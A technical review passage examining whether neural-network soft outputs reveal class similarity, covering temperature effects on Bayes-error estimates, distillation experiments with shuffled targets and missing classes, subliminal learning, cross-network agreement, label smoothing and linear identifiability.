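The study concerns the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a task. If one knew the true probabilities of the two classes for every picture, the Bayes error would be the average of the smaller one. Researchers sometimes estimate it by putting a network's probabilities in their place. For a picture whose two logits differ by d, the smaller probability at temperature T is

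1 / (1 + exp(|d|/T))

This rises steadily from 0 towards 1/2 as T increases, so some temperature will produce any given estimate between those limits. Changing T doesn't alter the network's decisions, so its test error stays the same.

Khandale measured the effect on eight tasks made from three image collections, with temperatures from 0.25 to 5. In the most extreme case, telling upper-body garments from other items in Fashion-MNIST, the test error stayed at 0.0015 while the estimate rose from 0.00016 to 0.159, a factor of 980. In every task, the estimate rose by a factor of at least 56. The estimates kept rising as the temperature passed about 1.25, where ECE was lowest.

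That last result doesn't by itself show that the estimate at the best-calibrated temperature is wrong, because an estimate that always rises with T cannot level off there. The stronger objection is that the estimate from a calibrated two-class network equals the network's own error rate, which is the Bayes error only if no better classifier is possible. The estimates for telling animals from artefacts in CIFAR-10 also differ. With temperatures fitted by cross-entropy, one network gave 0.017 and an average of five networks gave 0.020, while human votes on the same pictures gave 0.012. Apart from sampling error, the Bayes error cannot exceed any classifier's test error, yet both network estimates are higher than the test error of 0.0145 that Khandale reports for this task.

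The study used only two classes, so each picture has a single wrong class, which gets all the probability not given to the correct one. The study therefore shows how unstable the total probability on wrong classes is, but it can't show how a network divides that total among several wrong classes.

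## Do the gains from distillation prove that similarity is being passed on?

A student network often does better when it learns from a teacher's soft outputs than from labels alone. This gain shows that soft outputs contain something useful that labels lack. It doesn't prove that the probabilities on wrong classes carry information about which classes are alike, though researchers often take it as evidence of this. Part of the gain remains when researchers scramble the probabilities on the wrong classes, and students can learn from soft outputs even when the classes have nothing in common.

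### A digit the student never saw

The best-known evidence that distillation passes on similarity comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Hinton and his co-authors removed every 3 from the MNIST pictures they used to train a student. The student still received the teacher's soft outputs for pictures of the other nine digits, including the small probability the teacher gave to "3" on each picture. The student made 206 errors on the 10,000 test pictures, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes, so it recognised about 87% of the threes without having seen one in training.

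Most of the errors came from a bias for "3" that was much too low, probably because no picture in the student's training set called for a high probability on that class. Raising the bias by 3.5 cut the total to 109 errors, only 14 of them on threes, so the student got 98.6% of the threes right. Errors on the other digits rose from 73 to 95. The final figures are also slightly optimistic, because Hinton and his co-authors chose the value of 3.5 to give the best result on the test set. Even so, the student must have learned what a 3 looks like before the correction, because changing a single bias can't teach a network that.

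In a harder version, the student saw only 7s and 8s during training. It got 47.3% of the test pictures wrong. Lowering the biases of those two classes by 7.6 reduced the error to 13.2%. A student that had learned only to tell 7s from 8s would get about 80% wrong.

Similarity explains these results well. The teacher gives some 2s a higher probability of being a 3 than it gives other 2s, so the student can learn which shapes count towards "3". *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (2020) similarly argues that distillation passes on relationships between classes of photographs. When a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100 classified an image, it gave more probability to other classes in the same official group as the image's class, although this pattern was visible only at a high enough temperature.

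Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation*, repeated the missing-class experiment on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and added the opposite condition. When they removed all the pictures of a class but left its probability in the soft outputs for other pictures, accuracy on that class fell only a little. When they kept the pictures but set the class's probability to zero on all other pictures, accuracy on it fell to zero for students with one training picture per class and began to catch up only at 50 per class. Some of this loss could again come from a low bias, since every picture of another class now pushed the altered class's probability towards zero, while the remaining wrong classes kept theirs.

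### Shuffling the wrong classes

The distillation loss has one part for the target class and one for the wrong-class distribution. Zhao and colleagues tested each part separately on CIFAR-100, adding the ordinary loss on the labels every time. The table gives the students' accuracy in per cent.

| Student (teacher) | Labels only | Both parts | Target part only | Wrong-class part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
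| ResNet8×4 (ResNet32×4) | 72.50 | 73.63 | 68.63 | 74.26 |
| ShuffleNet-V1 (ResNet32×4) | 70.50 | 74.29 | 70.52 | 74.91 |
| WRN-16-2 (WRN-40-2) | 73.26 | 74.96 | 70.96 | 74.76 |
| ShuffleNet-V1 (WRN-40-2) | 70.50 | 74.92 | 70.62 | 75.12 |

The wrong-class part alone did about as well as both parts together, and the target part alone was useless or harmful. So the gain comes from the wrong classes, but the experiment doesn't show what the student learns from them. The student could be learning that cats are more like dogs than cows are, or simply that no wrong class should have a probability near zero.

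Separating these explanations requires targets that keep the teacher's probabilities but randomly shuffle those of the wrong classes. Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) had already run such a test in *Born-Again Neural Networks*. Their students had the same architecture as their teachers but started from different random weights. For each picture, they left the teacher's highest probability in place and shuffled the others. If the teacher gave a dog photograph 0.90 for "dog", 0.08 for "cat" and 0.02 for "car", the shuffled target might give 0.08 to "car" and 0.02 to "cat".

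The experiment used four sizes of DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. The table gives the test error in per cent, and its last column shows how much of the normal student's improvement over its teacher remained after shuffling.

| Network | Teacher | Normal student | Student with shuffled targets | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 32% |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.43 | 26% |
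| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.84 | 40% |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.34 | 61% |

Between about 26% and 61% of the gain remained with the shuffled targets. The rest disappeared when the probabilities no longer belonged to the right classes, as one would expect if similarity helps.

These percentages are rough because the differences are small. For DenseNet-90-60, the benefit of the shuffled targets is 26 of the 10,000 test pictures. Furlanello and his co-authors also trained a second normal student from each teacher, with a different random seed. For DenseNet-112-33, the second student's error was 17.61%, compared with 16.95% for the first. That difference is bigger than the benefit of shuffled targets in any of the four networks. Using the second student as the comparison would raise the share kept from 32% to 64%. All four students with shuffled targets beat their teachers,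 so there is probably some real benefit, but its size is uncertain.

It may seem odd that random targets help at all. The loss for one picture is −Σ t_j ln s_j, where t_j is the target probability of class j and s_j is the student's. Because this is linear in the targets, averaging over all possible shuffles gives the same loss as replacing every wrong-class target by

(1 − p_max) / (N − 1)

where p_max is the teacher's highest probability and N is the number of classes. On average, then, the student learns to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes, and to spread more of it when the teacher was less sure. Shuffling removes class similarity but keeps the teacher's confidence in each picture and the general softness of the targets. Either of these could account for the remaining gain.

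### Does the teacher's confidence matter?

The first possible explanation for the gains is that the teacher's outputs give some pictures more weight than others. When a student trains on labels, the gradient on the target's logit is s_t − 1, where s_t is the student's probability for the target. With soft outputs it is s_t − p_t, where p_t is the teacher's probability. When p_t is low, training therefore pushes the student less strongly towards the label, which resembles giving that picture less weight.

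To test this, Furlanello and colleagues discarded the wrong-class probabilities and trained students on ordinary labels, weighting each picture by the teacher's highest probability for it. The error fell from 18.25% to 17.84% for DenseNet-112-33 and from 17.69% to 17.42% for DenseNet-90-60. It stayed at 17.16% for the third network and rose from 16.87% to 17.12% for the largest. They count this as an improvement in three networks out of four, but their results show two improvements and a tie.

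Gu, Wu and Tresp (2020), in *Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation*, added two controls. In one, they shuffled the confidence weights among the pictures in each training batch, so a picture usually got a weight meant for another. In the other, they drew the weights at random between 0.5 and 1. Their teacher had ten convolutional layers and an accuracy of 90.04% on CIFAR-10. The table gives the students' mean accuracy over five runs, in per cent.

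| Training method | Eight-layer student | Six-layer student |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 86.86 | 85.18 |
| Full soft outputs | 88.48 | 86.55 |
| Soft outputs with wrong classes shuffled | 87.73 | 86.30 |
| Labels, weighted by teacher's confidence | 87.03 | 85.65 |
| Labels, same weights shuffled among pictures | 87.41 | 85.74 |
| Labels, random weights | 87.22 | 85.25 |

Giving the weights to the wrong pictures worked at least as well as giving them to the right ones, so the small benefit of weighting didn't depend on the teacher identifying which pictures were hard. Gu and his co-authors suspect that uneven weights help training move past points where it would otherwise stall, but they didn't test this.

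The eight-layer student kept 54% of the gain when the wrong classes were shuffled, and the six-layer student kept 82%. The eight-layer student's remaining gap of 0.75 percentage points is large compared with the variation between runs, but the six-layer student's gap of 0.25 points could be due to chance.

Confidence may matter more when the training data are difficult. When Zhao and colleagues altered CIFAR-100 pictures more heavily during training, adding the target part to the wrong-class part improved accuracy by 1.51 percentage points for one student and 0.85 for another. It added 0.64 points when 30% of the labels were wrong and made no difference when 10% were. Networks can classify the ordinary CIFAR-100 training pictures perfectly, so a teacher's confidence varies little among them and contains little information.

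### Does any softening of the targets help?

The second possibility is regularisation: soft targets may help simply by preventing the student from becoming overconfident. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (2019) describes distillation as a learned form of label smoothing, with the two becoming more alike as the temperature rises. According to Gu and colleagues, it also found that a poorly trained teacher can significantly improve a much more accurate student. Such a teacher presumably has little reliable knowledge of which classes are alike.

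Two later papers reject this explanation. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared distillation with label smoothing on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The two methods gave similar improvements with the full training set, but their effects differed substantially with less data, and only distillation used the examples efficiently. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) compared them in language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Distillation helped most on tokens that were hard to predict, while label smoothing should help most on easy ones. However, the figures for label smoothing were calculated from a formula, and only those for distillation were measured.

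These results count against uniform smoothing, which softens every example's target by the same amount. They don't rule out smoothing that varies with the teacher's confidence, which shuffled targets provide on average. Frank and Davis's finding, described in the section on temperature, is more relevant. Their students did worse with targets that were just as soft but treated all wrong classes alike.

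Regularisation is least convincing as an explanation for the gains when there are very few training pictures. Qin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ten randomly chosen ImageNet pictures per class. Its accuracy was 3.9% with labels and 23.9% with soft outputs. With 200 pictures per class, the figures were 37.8% and 56.8%. Gains this large suggest that the soft outputs supply information the student could not get from so few labelled pictures.

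Gu and his co-authors also tested similarity that didn't come from a teacher. Their method computes, for each class, a map of the parts of a picture that support it. It gives the target class a probability of 0.9 and divides the other 0.1 among the wrong classes according to how closely their maps match the target's. On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of a small ResNet from 90.26% to 91.21%. Shuffling the probabilities among the wrong classes reduced the gain, but accuracy stayed above the 90.52% the network reached with label smoothing. Here too, similarity seems to add to the benefit of soft targets.

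### Which wrong classes matter?

If similarity helps, a few closely related classes might account for most of the gain from distillation. To test this on Tiny ImageNet, Qin and colleagues ranked the classes in each soft output by probability, swapped the class in one position with the class in last place, and trained a new student on the altered outputs. They did this for each position in turn and compared each student's accuracy with that of a student trained on unaltered outputs. Swaps near the top greatly reduced accuracy, while swaps further down had little effect. Qin and colleagues concluded that the top positions contain information about similarity and the rest contain noise.

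The first half of this conclusion is stronger than the second. Swapping a class with the last one changes the gradient on each of the two logits by the difference between their probabilities. If these are 0.001 and 0.0001, the change is only 0.0009, so the swap would hardly affect the student whether or not the difference was meaningful. The class in first place is also often the target, so damage from swapping it is not evidence about wrong classes.

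Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the lower-ranked probabilities do matter when taken together. The teacher had trained for only seven epochs and was 11% accurate. Students given all 200 probabilities needed about ten pictures per class to match it. When Qin and her co-authors kept only the 32 highest probabilities and set the rest to zero, students needed about 40 per class. Part of the harm may have come from the remaining values no longer summing to one, but it would be premature to dismiss everything below the top few classes as noise.

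### Copying the whole function

Even when the gains from distillation depend on which wrong class gets which probability, the student may be learning something other than class similarity. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* describes a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. With enough soft outputs, a student can reconstruct that mapping, including parts that have nothing to do with similarity.

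Suppose the teacher's logit for "3" is 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two features of a picture. On a picture with features (1, 0) the logit is 2, and on one with features (1, 1) it is 1. Only the weights 2 and −1 fit both results, so a student that knows the form of the function can now work out the logit for any picture. For a real 3 with features (3, −2), it gets 8. Neither of the first two pictures has to look like a 3. (Soft outputs reveal only differences between logits, but a classifier needs nothing more.)

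Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested this with data that contain no similarity between classes. In one experiment, each input was a list of 1,600 random numbers, randomly assigned to one of two classes. The teacher, a linear classifier, could only memorise the labels. The student was then trained on the teacher's logits for 80% of the examples. In theory, it can recover the teacher's 1,600 weights once it has at least 1,600 examples. In the experiment, when it had about 1,600 examples from a full set of 2,000, it classified at least 99% of the remaining examples correctly, whereas a student trained on labels could only have guessed.

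Larger networks gave similar results. Behrens and Zdeborová fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to memorise 6,000 random number sequences, each with one of 1,000 random classes. Students trained on its soft outputs for 20% of the sequences classified 21% of the rest correctly. This rose to 52% when they were trained on half the sequences and 65% when they were trained on 80%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

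They also repeated the missing-class experiment on random data with 100 classes. A student that had seen no examples of one class still classified its hidden examples well, as long as the soft outputs for other examples included that class. When they removed the class from those outputs instead, accuracy on it fell sharply. The experiments with digits and photographs showed the same pattern, but in the random data no class resembled any other.

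Hinton's missing-digit result shows that soft outputs describe the teacher's function well enough for a student to reconstruct how the teacher treats a class the student never saw. It doesn't establish by itself that the student learned about similarity. On MNIST, the teacher's function must reflect the real shapes of digits, because the teacher recognises 3s it was not trained on. But that evidence comes from the teacher's own accuracy, and the gain from distillation adds little to it.

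A student can also copy its teacher's failure to learn a rule. Behrens and Zdeborová trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They stopped training one teacher after it had memorised its examples but before it had learned the general rule. At a temperature of 10, its students recovered answers that the teacher had memorised and they had never seen, but didn't learn the rule, even after training five times as long as the teacher. At a temperature of 0.1, the soft outputs were almost the same as plain labels, and students with enough examples learned the rule and outperformed the teacher.

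### Learning from outputs without meaning

A student can learn about digits from soft outputs even when none of those outputs stands for a digit. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues added three extra logits to an MNIST classifier, trained a teacher on the usual ten, and then trained a student only on the teacher's three extra logits. The student classified more than 50% of the test digits correctly, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026).

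In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times, training the student on pictures of random noise. The training used no pictures of digits, no labels and none of the teacher's ten digit logits. The student's accuracy averaged 55% and ranged from 26% to 76%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

The student and the teacher must start from the same random weights. To see why, suppose the teacher takes one small training step, −εg, where g is the gradient of the digit loss. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the extra logits with respect to the weights, this step changes the extra logits by −εJg. The student, still at the starting weights, now takes a step to reduce the squared difference between its extra logits and the teacher's. With learning rate η, that step is −ηεJᵀJg, and it changes the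 digit loss by approximately

g · (−ηεJᵀJg) = −ηε‖Jg‖²

This is never positive, so copying the extra logits cannot make the student worse at recognising digits, and usually makes it slightly better. The calculation covers only one small step, but Kitkana and Arora found that the effect continued through training. In 78% of steps, the student's update pointed slightly in the direction that reduces the digit loss. When they removed that component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student learned the extra logits just as well.

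Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, directly tested the effect of starting weights. A student that shared its teacher's starting weights reached 75%, while one with different starting weights reached 9.5%. Freezing the hidden layer prevented any learning, so the information passes through the part of the network that the extra logits share with the digit logits. Noise worked better than real MNIST pictures, which Li and her co-authors attribute to noise activating more of the network.

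This effect can't explain the gains in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, where students started from different random weights, or in Hinton's MNIST experiments, where the student was smaller than the teacher. But Kitkana and Arora point out that engineers often start a student from weights derived from its teacher. The GPT-2 teacher and students in Behrens and Zdeborová's experiment also started from pre-trained weights, which may have contributed to their result. When teacher and student share starting weights, an improvement is weak evidence that class similarity is being passed on, unless the improvement also appears in students that start from different weights and shrinks when the wrong classes' probabilities are shuffled.

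## Would another network give the same similarities?

If a network ranks "cat" above "truck" for dogs because of what dogs look like, a second network trained on the same pictures should usually do the same. If the ranking depends on the random numbers that training started from, the second network will often rank them differently. Comparing networks can therefore reveal rankings that are accidents of a single training run. But as with Kang and Kim's comparison, a shared pattern doesn't necessarily come from the pictures.

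### Small and large networks

In *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch*, Li, Fan and colleagues trained several sizes of ResNeXt, a common image network, on CIFAR-10. For each of the 50,000 training pictures, they ranked the ten classes by each network's logits. Spearman's rank correlation between two networks' rankings, averaged over the pictures, was almost always above 0.85. This result holds at any temperature, because changing the temperature doesn't change the ranks.

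The rankings include the target class, however, and on training pictures both networks nearly always put the target first. Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (N(N² − 1))

where d is the difference between a class's two ranks and N is the number of classes. If the target comes first in both rankings and the other nine classes are in random order, Σd² averages 120, which gives a correlation of 1 − 720/990, or 0.27. A reported value of 0.85 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.79 among the nine wrong classes. That is still strong agreement.

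The same correction applies to their estimate of 0.875 for the probability that the larger network ranks two classes in the same order as the smaller one. Leaving out the pairs that include the target lowers this to about 0.84.

The use of training pictures is harder to correct for. Neural collapse makes a network treat all training pictures of a class more alike, so two networks could agree this well just because both learned that dogs in general resemble cats, even if they disagree about which particular dog looks like a horse. A test would be to compare the first network's ranking for one dog with the second network's ranking for a different dog. If the correlation stayed near 0.79, the agreement would be about classes, not individual pictures.

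Li, Fan and colleagues compared the three highest-ranked classes of a smaller and a larger ResNeXt on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. The two networks had all three classes in common for 21.6% of the training pictures and exactly two for 56.4%. One of the shared classes is almost always the target, so both leading wrong classes matched for about a fifth of the pictures and one of the two matched for over half. If the wrong classes had been picked at random, these figures would be about 0.005% and 2%.

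### Testing the order within a group

For each of five target classes in CIFAR-100, Li, Fan and colleagues wrote down a reference order of the four other classes in its official group. For maples, the order was oak, willow, pine, palm. They used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how closely three networks of increasing size followed these orders. The averages were 0.643, 0.657 and 0.647, so size made almost no difference to the average.

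These figures also include the target. With five classes, four of the ten pairs contain it, so a network that always ranks the target first and orders the rest at random would score 0.4. The table removes this effect, assuming the target always comes first, so a value of 0 means no agreement beyond chance.

| Target class and reference order | ResNet20 | WideResNet28-3 | ResNeXt29 |
|---|---|---|---|
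| hamster: mouse, rabbit, squirrel, shrew | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| dolphin: whale, seal, otter, beaver | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| apple: sweet pepper, orange, pear, mushroom | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| orchid: tulip, rose, poppy, sunflower | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| maple: oak, willow, pine, palm | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

Although the average is stable, the results differ greatly between classes. All three networks followed the reference orders for hamsters and dolphins fairly closely, but the largest network followed the one for orchids hardly better than chance. Even the high scores are partly circular, because the reference orders came from the average outputs of networks trained on the same data. The scores therefore measure how well a class average describes individual pictures, not whether the networks have found the right order.

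A second test avoids this problem. Li, Fan and colleagues combined five collections of digits into one task with 50 classes, so that a handwritten 3 and a 3 from a photographed house number had different labels. They took the expected order of similarity from earlier research on how well training on one collection carries over to another. For example, a digit from MNIST should be more similar to the same digit in USPS, which is also handwritten, than in SVHN, which contains house numbers. The networks' similarities almost always matched this order, whatever the size of the network. But telling scanned handwriting from photographs is much easier than deciding whether a maple looks more like an oak or a willow.

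### Why larger networks seem to distinguish less

The order stayed about as consistent, but the differences between the probabilities shrank. The standard deviation of the raw probabilities of the four wrong classes in each group averaged 0.025 for ResNet20, 0.010 for WideResNet28-3 and 0.008 for ResNeXt29. Li, Fan and colleagues conclude that larger networks distinguish less between wrong classes, and suggest that this is why they are sometimes worse teachers.

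However, as the section on temperature showed, a higher target logit shrinks the raw spread even if the wrong-class logits don't change. For the dog photograph in the four-class example, the raw probabilities of the wrong classes have a spread of 0.073 at T = 4. Raising the "dog" logit from 8 to 14.5 reduces the spread to 0.023, about the same threefold drop as between ResNet20 and ResNeXt29, but the wrong-class distribution stays at 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15.

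Li, Fan and colleagues recognise that the cause could be a higher logit for the target, more equal logits for the wrong classes, or both. In their measurements, larger networks gave pictures of the same class more similar representations and pictures of different classes less similar ones, which could have either effect. Only more equal wrong-class logits would mean that the network had lost information about similarity. Calculating the spread after rescaling the wrong-class probabilities to sum to one would remove the effect of the target's logit, but the published figures use the raw probabilities.

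### Different architectures

Filus and Domańska (2025), in *How CNNs and ViTs perceive similarities between categories*, compared 42 ImageNet networks, including convolutional networks and transformers. They measured the similarity of two classes by the cosine of the angle between the classes' weight vectors, so their tables of similarities describe the last layer and not the outputs. The tables were broadly alike across networks, especially within a family of architectures and when the comparison covered only animals. Small networks designed for mobile devices differed most from the rest.

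The paper lists the classes that five of the networks place closest to a few example classes. All five put "snowmobile" closest to "ski" and "valley" closest to "alp". The lists differ more further down, and one mobile network places "chain saw" among the five classes closest to "ski".

How similar two tables appear also depends on the measure used to compare them. Filus and Domańska compared each network's table with one based on WordNet. The cosine similarity was between 0.82 and 0.86 for all 42 networks, but Spearman's correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.38. Cosine similarity is high for any two tables whose entries are mostly positive and of similar size, so a high value is weak evidence that they rank classes in the same order.

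Agreement can be much lower between networks that learned their features in different ways. *How Far Is Too Far?* took three networks that had learned from pictures without labels (DINOv1, DINOv2 and MAE) and trained only a new last layer on ImageNet's labels. Spearman's correlation between the resulting tables and the average table of ten ordinary classifiers was 0.25 for DINOv1, 0.24 for DINOv2 and 0.56 for MAE. Each new layer had only 90 training pictures per class, so some of the disagreement could be noise. Low accuracy doesn't explain it, though, because DINOv2 was the most accurate of the three and MAE by far the least.

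Tables that disagree this much can still lead to the same broad conclusion. In the same study, the researchers pasted objects onto backgrounds from pictures of other classes and tested 35 networks on the resulting images. Accuracy was 14.5 percentage points lower for the least similar pairs of classes than for the most similar pairs according to the original table, and 12.0 points lower according to the average of the three new tables.

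Networks also share many of their mistakes. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) tested ten architectures on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light at each pixel. Of the pixels that at least one network misclassified, 30% were misclassified by at least seven. Where all ten failed, 83% of the errors were cases of mistaking one particular class for another particular class, and the reverse error was rare. The two classes were never next to each other in the scene, so the networks confused them because of their spectra, not their location.

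Shared mistakes need a correction for chance, since two networks that both overuse the label "dog" will often make the same error. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) describes a measure that considers only the pictures both systems get wrong:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two networks choose the same wrong class 60% of the time and would do so 20% of the time by chance, the score is 0.5. This score uses only each network's top class. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes a measure based on the full output probabilities, which also captures agreement on lower-ranked classes. But when both networks give the right answer nearly all the probability, that answer dominates the measure, so for studying similarity it would be better to apply the measure to the wrong-class distributions.

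### The same network, trained again

Some of the difference between a small and a large network would also appear between two small ones trained with different random seeds. The seed usually sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training pictures. According to earlier research cited in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024), changing a single bit of the starting weights is enough to produce a very different network.

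Overall accuracy doesn't show this variation. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites an experiment with 50 seeds in which the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet had a standard deviation of only 0.1%. The paper's own experiments measured certified robustness, which concerns whether one can prove that small changes to an input won't change the network's answer, and found a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds. Similarities may vary less than robustness does, but stable accuracy is no evidence that they are stable.

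Individual predictions vary more than accuracy does from one training run to the next. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that identical ResNets, when retrained, often chose different classes for the same picture. They disagreed more often on misclassified pictures, which have the most influence on a table of mistakes or mean probabilities.

The seed seems to matter most early in training. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) reports that most early mistakes went to a few classes, and that the order of the training pictures helped determine the early predictions. Sensible groups, such as animals or trees, formed later. Some specific confusions are very stable. In the hyperspectral experiment, all ten architectures misclassified the same 1,779 pixels when trained with one of the seeds, and 1,156 of these with all five seeds.

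Li, Fan and colleagues mention that retraining the same network can change the order of its logits, but they don't measure by how much. Their correlation of 0.85 between ResNeXts of different sizes therefore has no baseline. It would show that size affects the ranking only if ResNeXts of the same size had a higher correlation, such as 0.95. Training several networks of each size and comparing the correlations within and between sizes would test this.

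### Label smoothing

Some training methods change the wrong-class distribution directly. Label smoothing replaces the target's label of 1 with 1 − α + α/N and gives every wrong class α/N, where α is usually small. The derivative of the loss with respect to a wrong class's logit then changes from p_j to

p_j − α/N

With ten classes and α = 0.1, α/N is 0.01. Training with label smoothing lowers the logit of a wrong class with a probability of 0.03 but raises that of one with a probability of 0.001, whereas ordinary training lowers both. Label smoothing therefore pulls the probability of every wrong class towards 0.01, and the loss on a picture is lowest when they all reach it. A network trained this way may give more total probability to wrong classes than an ordinary one, while the way it divides that probability among them contains less information.

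Researchers have disagreed about whether this makes a network a bad teacher. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* found that it does, while *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* defended such teachers, partly because label smoothing moves similar classes further apart in the representation and so makes them easier for the student to distinguish.

Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, found that the answer depends on the distillation temperature. They trained a ResNet-50 teacher with label smoothing on ImageNet and used it to train a smaller student. At T = 1, the student kept the larger distance between standard and miniature poodles. At higher temperatures, its representations of each class spread out towards similar classes, and much of the benefit disappeared. They recommend T = 1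 with such teachers and say a higher temperature can't bring back the lost information.

The dispute is mainly about how well students perform, and both sides accept that smoothing removes some information about similarity. A teacher trained with label smoothing could produce good students and still be poor for studying which classes a network treats as alike. The spread towards similar classes suggests that the teacher's outputs still contain some information about class similarity, though the spread could also come from features the student learned on its own.

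### Other training choices

CutMix, a common form of data augmentation, replaces part of one picture with a piece of another and mixes the labels in proportion. A dog picture with 30% of its area taken from a truck picture gets the label 0.7 "dog" and 0.3 "truck". These labels teach the network to divide probability according to how much of each object is visible, but they don't teach it that dogs are more like cats than trucks, because the second picture is chosen at random. After such training, a high probability for "truck" on a dog picture may be more likely to mean that part of a truck is in view.

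Adelöw and colleagues found that CutMix raised the accuracy of a DenseNet-169 on CIFAR-100 from 76.6% to 79.3%, but they didn't measure its effect on the probabilities of wrong classes. They did measure this for their own method, which trains a network on its own accumulated outputs. The method grouped related classes more clearly and gave wrong classes higher probabilities than ordinary training did. The clearer groups aren't necessarily more accurate, because the method feeds the network's similarities back to it as training targets.

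Weight decay, which penalises large weights, tends to make logits smaller. If it shrinks all of them by the same factor, the effect is the same as raising the temperature. But changing the penalty's strength can also affect how far neural collapse goes, and adjusting the temperature can't correct for that.

The length of training matters too, and some architectures develop similarities faster than others. *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* tracked the class weight vectors of six networks. The most similar classes moved closer together until about epoch 15 in convolutional networks and epoch 40 in transformers, and then moved apart again before settling. After five epochs, a ResNet-18 already separated animals from artefacts clearly, while a transformer called SwinV2 barely did. By epoch 200, their tables had almost the same structure. A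 comparison at epoch 5 would have mistaken a difference in speed for a lasting difference in what the networks learn. (The transformers also trained with CutMix and the convolutional networks did not, so architecture may not be the only reason for the difference in speed.)

### Averaging over several networks

Averaging the tables of several networks reduces the part of the pattern that depends on the seed. Suppose that each table is the sum of a shared pattern and independent random deviations of the same size, and that any two tables have a correlation of r. The averages of two separate sets of M networks then have a correlation of

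M·r / (1 + (M − 1)·r)

If r is 0.5, this gives 0.75 for sets of three networks and 0.91 for sets of ten. Networks from the same family usually have more in common than this assumes, so ten ResNets may reveal less about what other architectures would learn than a mixed set of ten would.

Averaging raw probabilities over several networks gives the less confident networks more influence, just as averaging over pictures favours the less certain ones. Averaging log-probabilities avoids this but gives more weight to networks with larger logit gaps. *How Far Is Too Far?* solved a similar problem with its ten tables of weight similarities by rescaling each to the same mean and standard deviation before averaging.

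Averaging outputs also improves accuracy. Adelöw and colleagues found that an ensemble of three DenseNet-169 networks was 79.8% accurate on CIFAR-100, compared with 76.6% for a single network. The gain could come entirely from better choices of the top class, so it doesn't show that the ensemble's similarities are more accurate.

Errors that all the networks share remain in the average. Such errors can be common among language models answering multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one large set of results, every pair of models chose the same wrong answer more often than chance, and more accurate models tended to agree more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and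 the best single model on 90.5%.

When a claim is about one particular network, other networks are more useful for checking which of its rankings would recur than for averaging with it. Suppose that on dog pictures, the mean log-ratio of "cat" to "horse" is 1.4, 1.1, 1.6, 1.2 and 1.3 in five networks trained with different seeds, and that of "frog" to "ship" is 0.5, −0.4, 0.3, −0.6 and 0.4. All five networks rank "cat" above "horse", but the order of "frog" and "ship" changes with the seed, so a researcher who had trained only the first network could have mistaken its ranking of "frog" above "ship" for a fact about the data.

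## How much do the outputs reveal about the network's internal representation?

Even if the same ranking of the wrong classes recurs in every retrained network, that isn't enough to conclude that the networks represent dogs and cats similarly, because the ranking describes only their outputs. In the best case, the outputs determine the last-layer representation up to a simple transformation. They determine less in ordinary image classifiers, and they reveal very little about earlier layers.

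### When two networks give identical outputs

Suppose two networks give every class the same probability on every possible picture. Under a condition explained below, their representations h and h′ must then be linear transformations of each other, so that h(x) = A·h′(x) with the same invertible matrix A for every picture x. This result, known as linear identifiability, is the starting point for Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*

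The proof uses the log-ratios between classes. Let M be the length of the representation. Choose one reference class and M other classes, subtract the reference class's weight vector from each of the others, and make the differences the columns of a matrix L. Leaving biases aside, the log-ratios of the M classes to the reference class are Lᵀh(x). The second network's are L′ᵀh′(x). If the outputs are the same, so are the log-ratios:

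Lᵀh(x) = L′ᵀh′(x), and therefore h(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ·h′(x)

Biases would only add a constant vector. The last step requires L to be invertible, so the differences between class weight vectors must span all M dimensions. The representations of the pictures must also span all M dimensions, or A might not be invertible.

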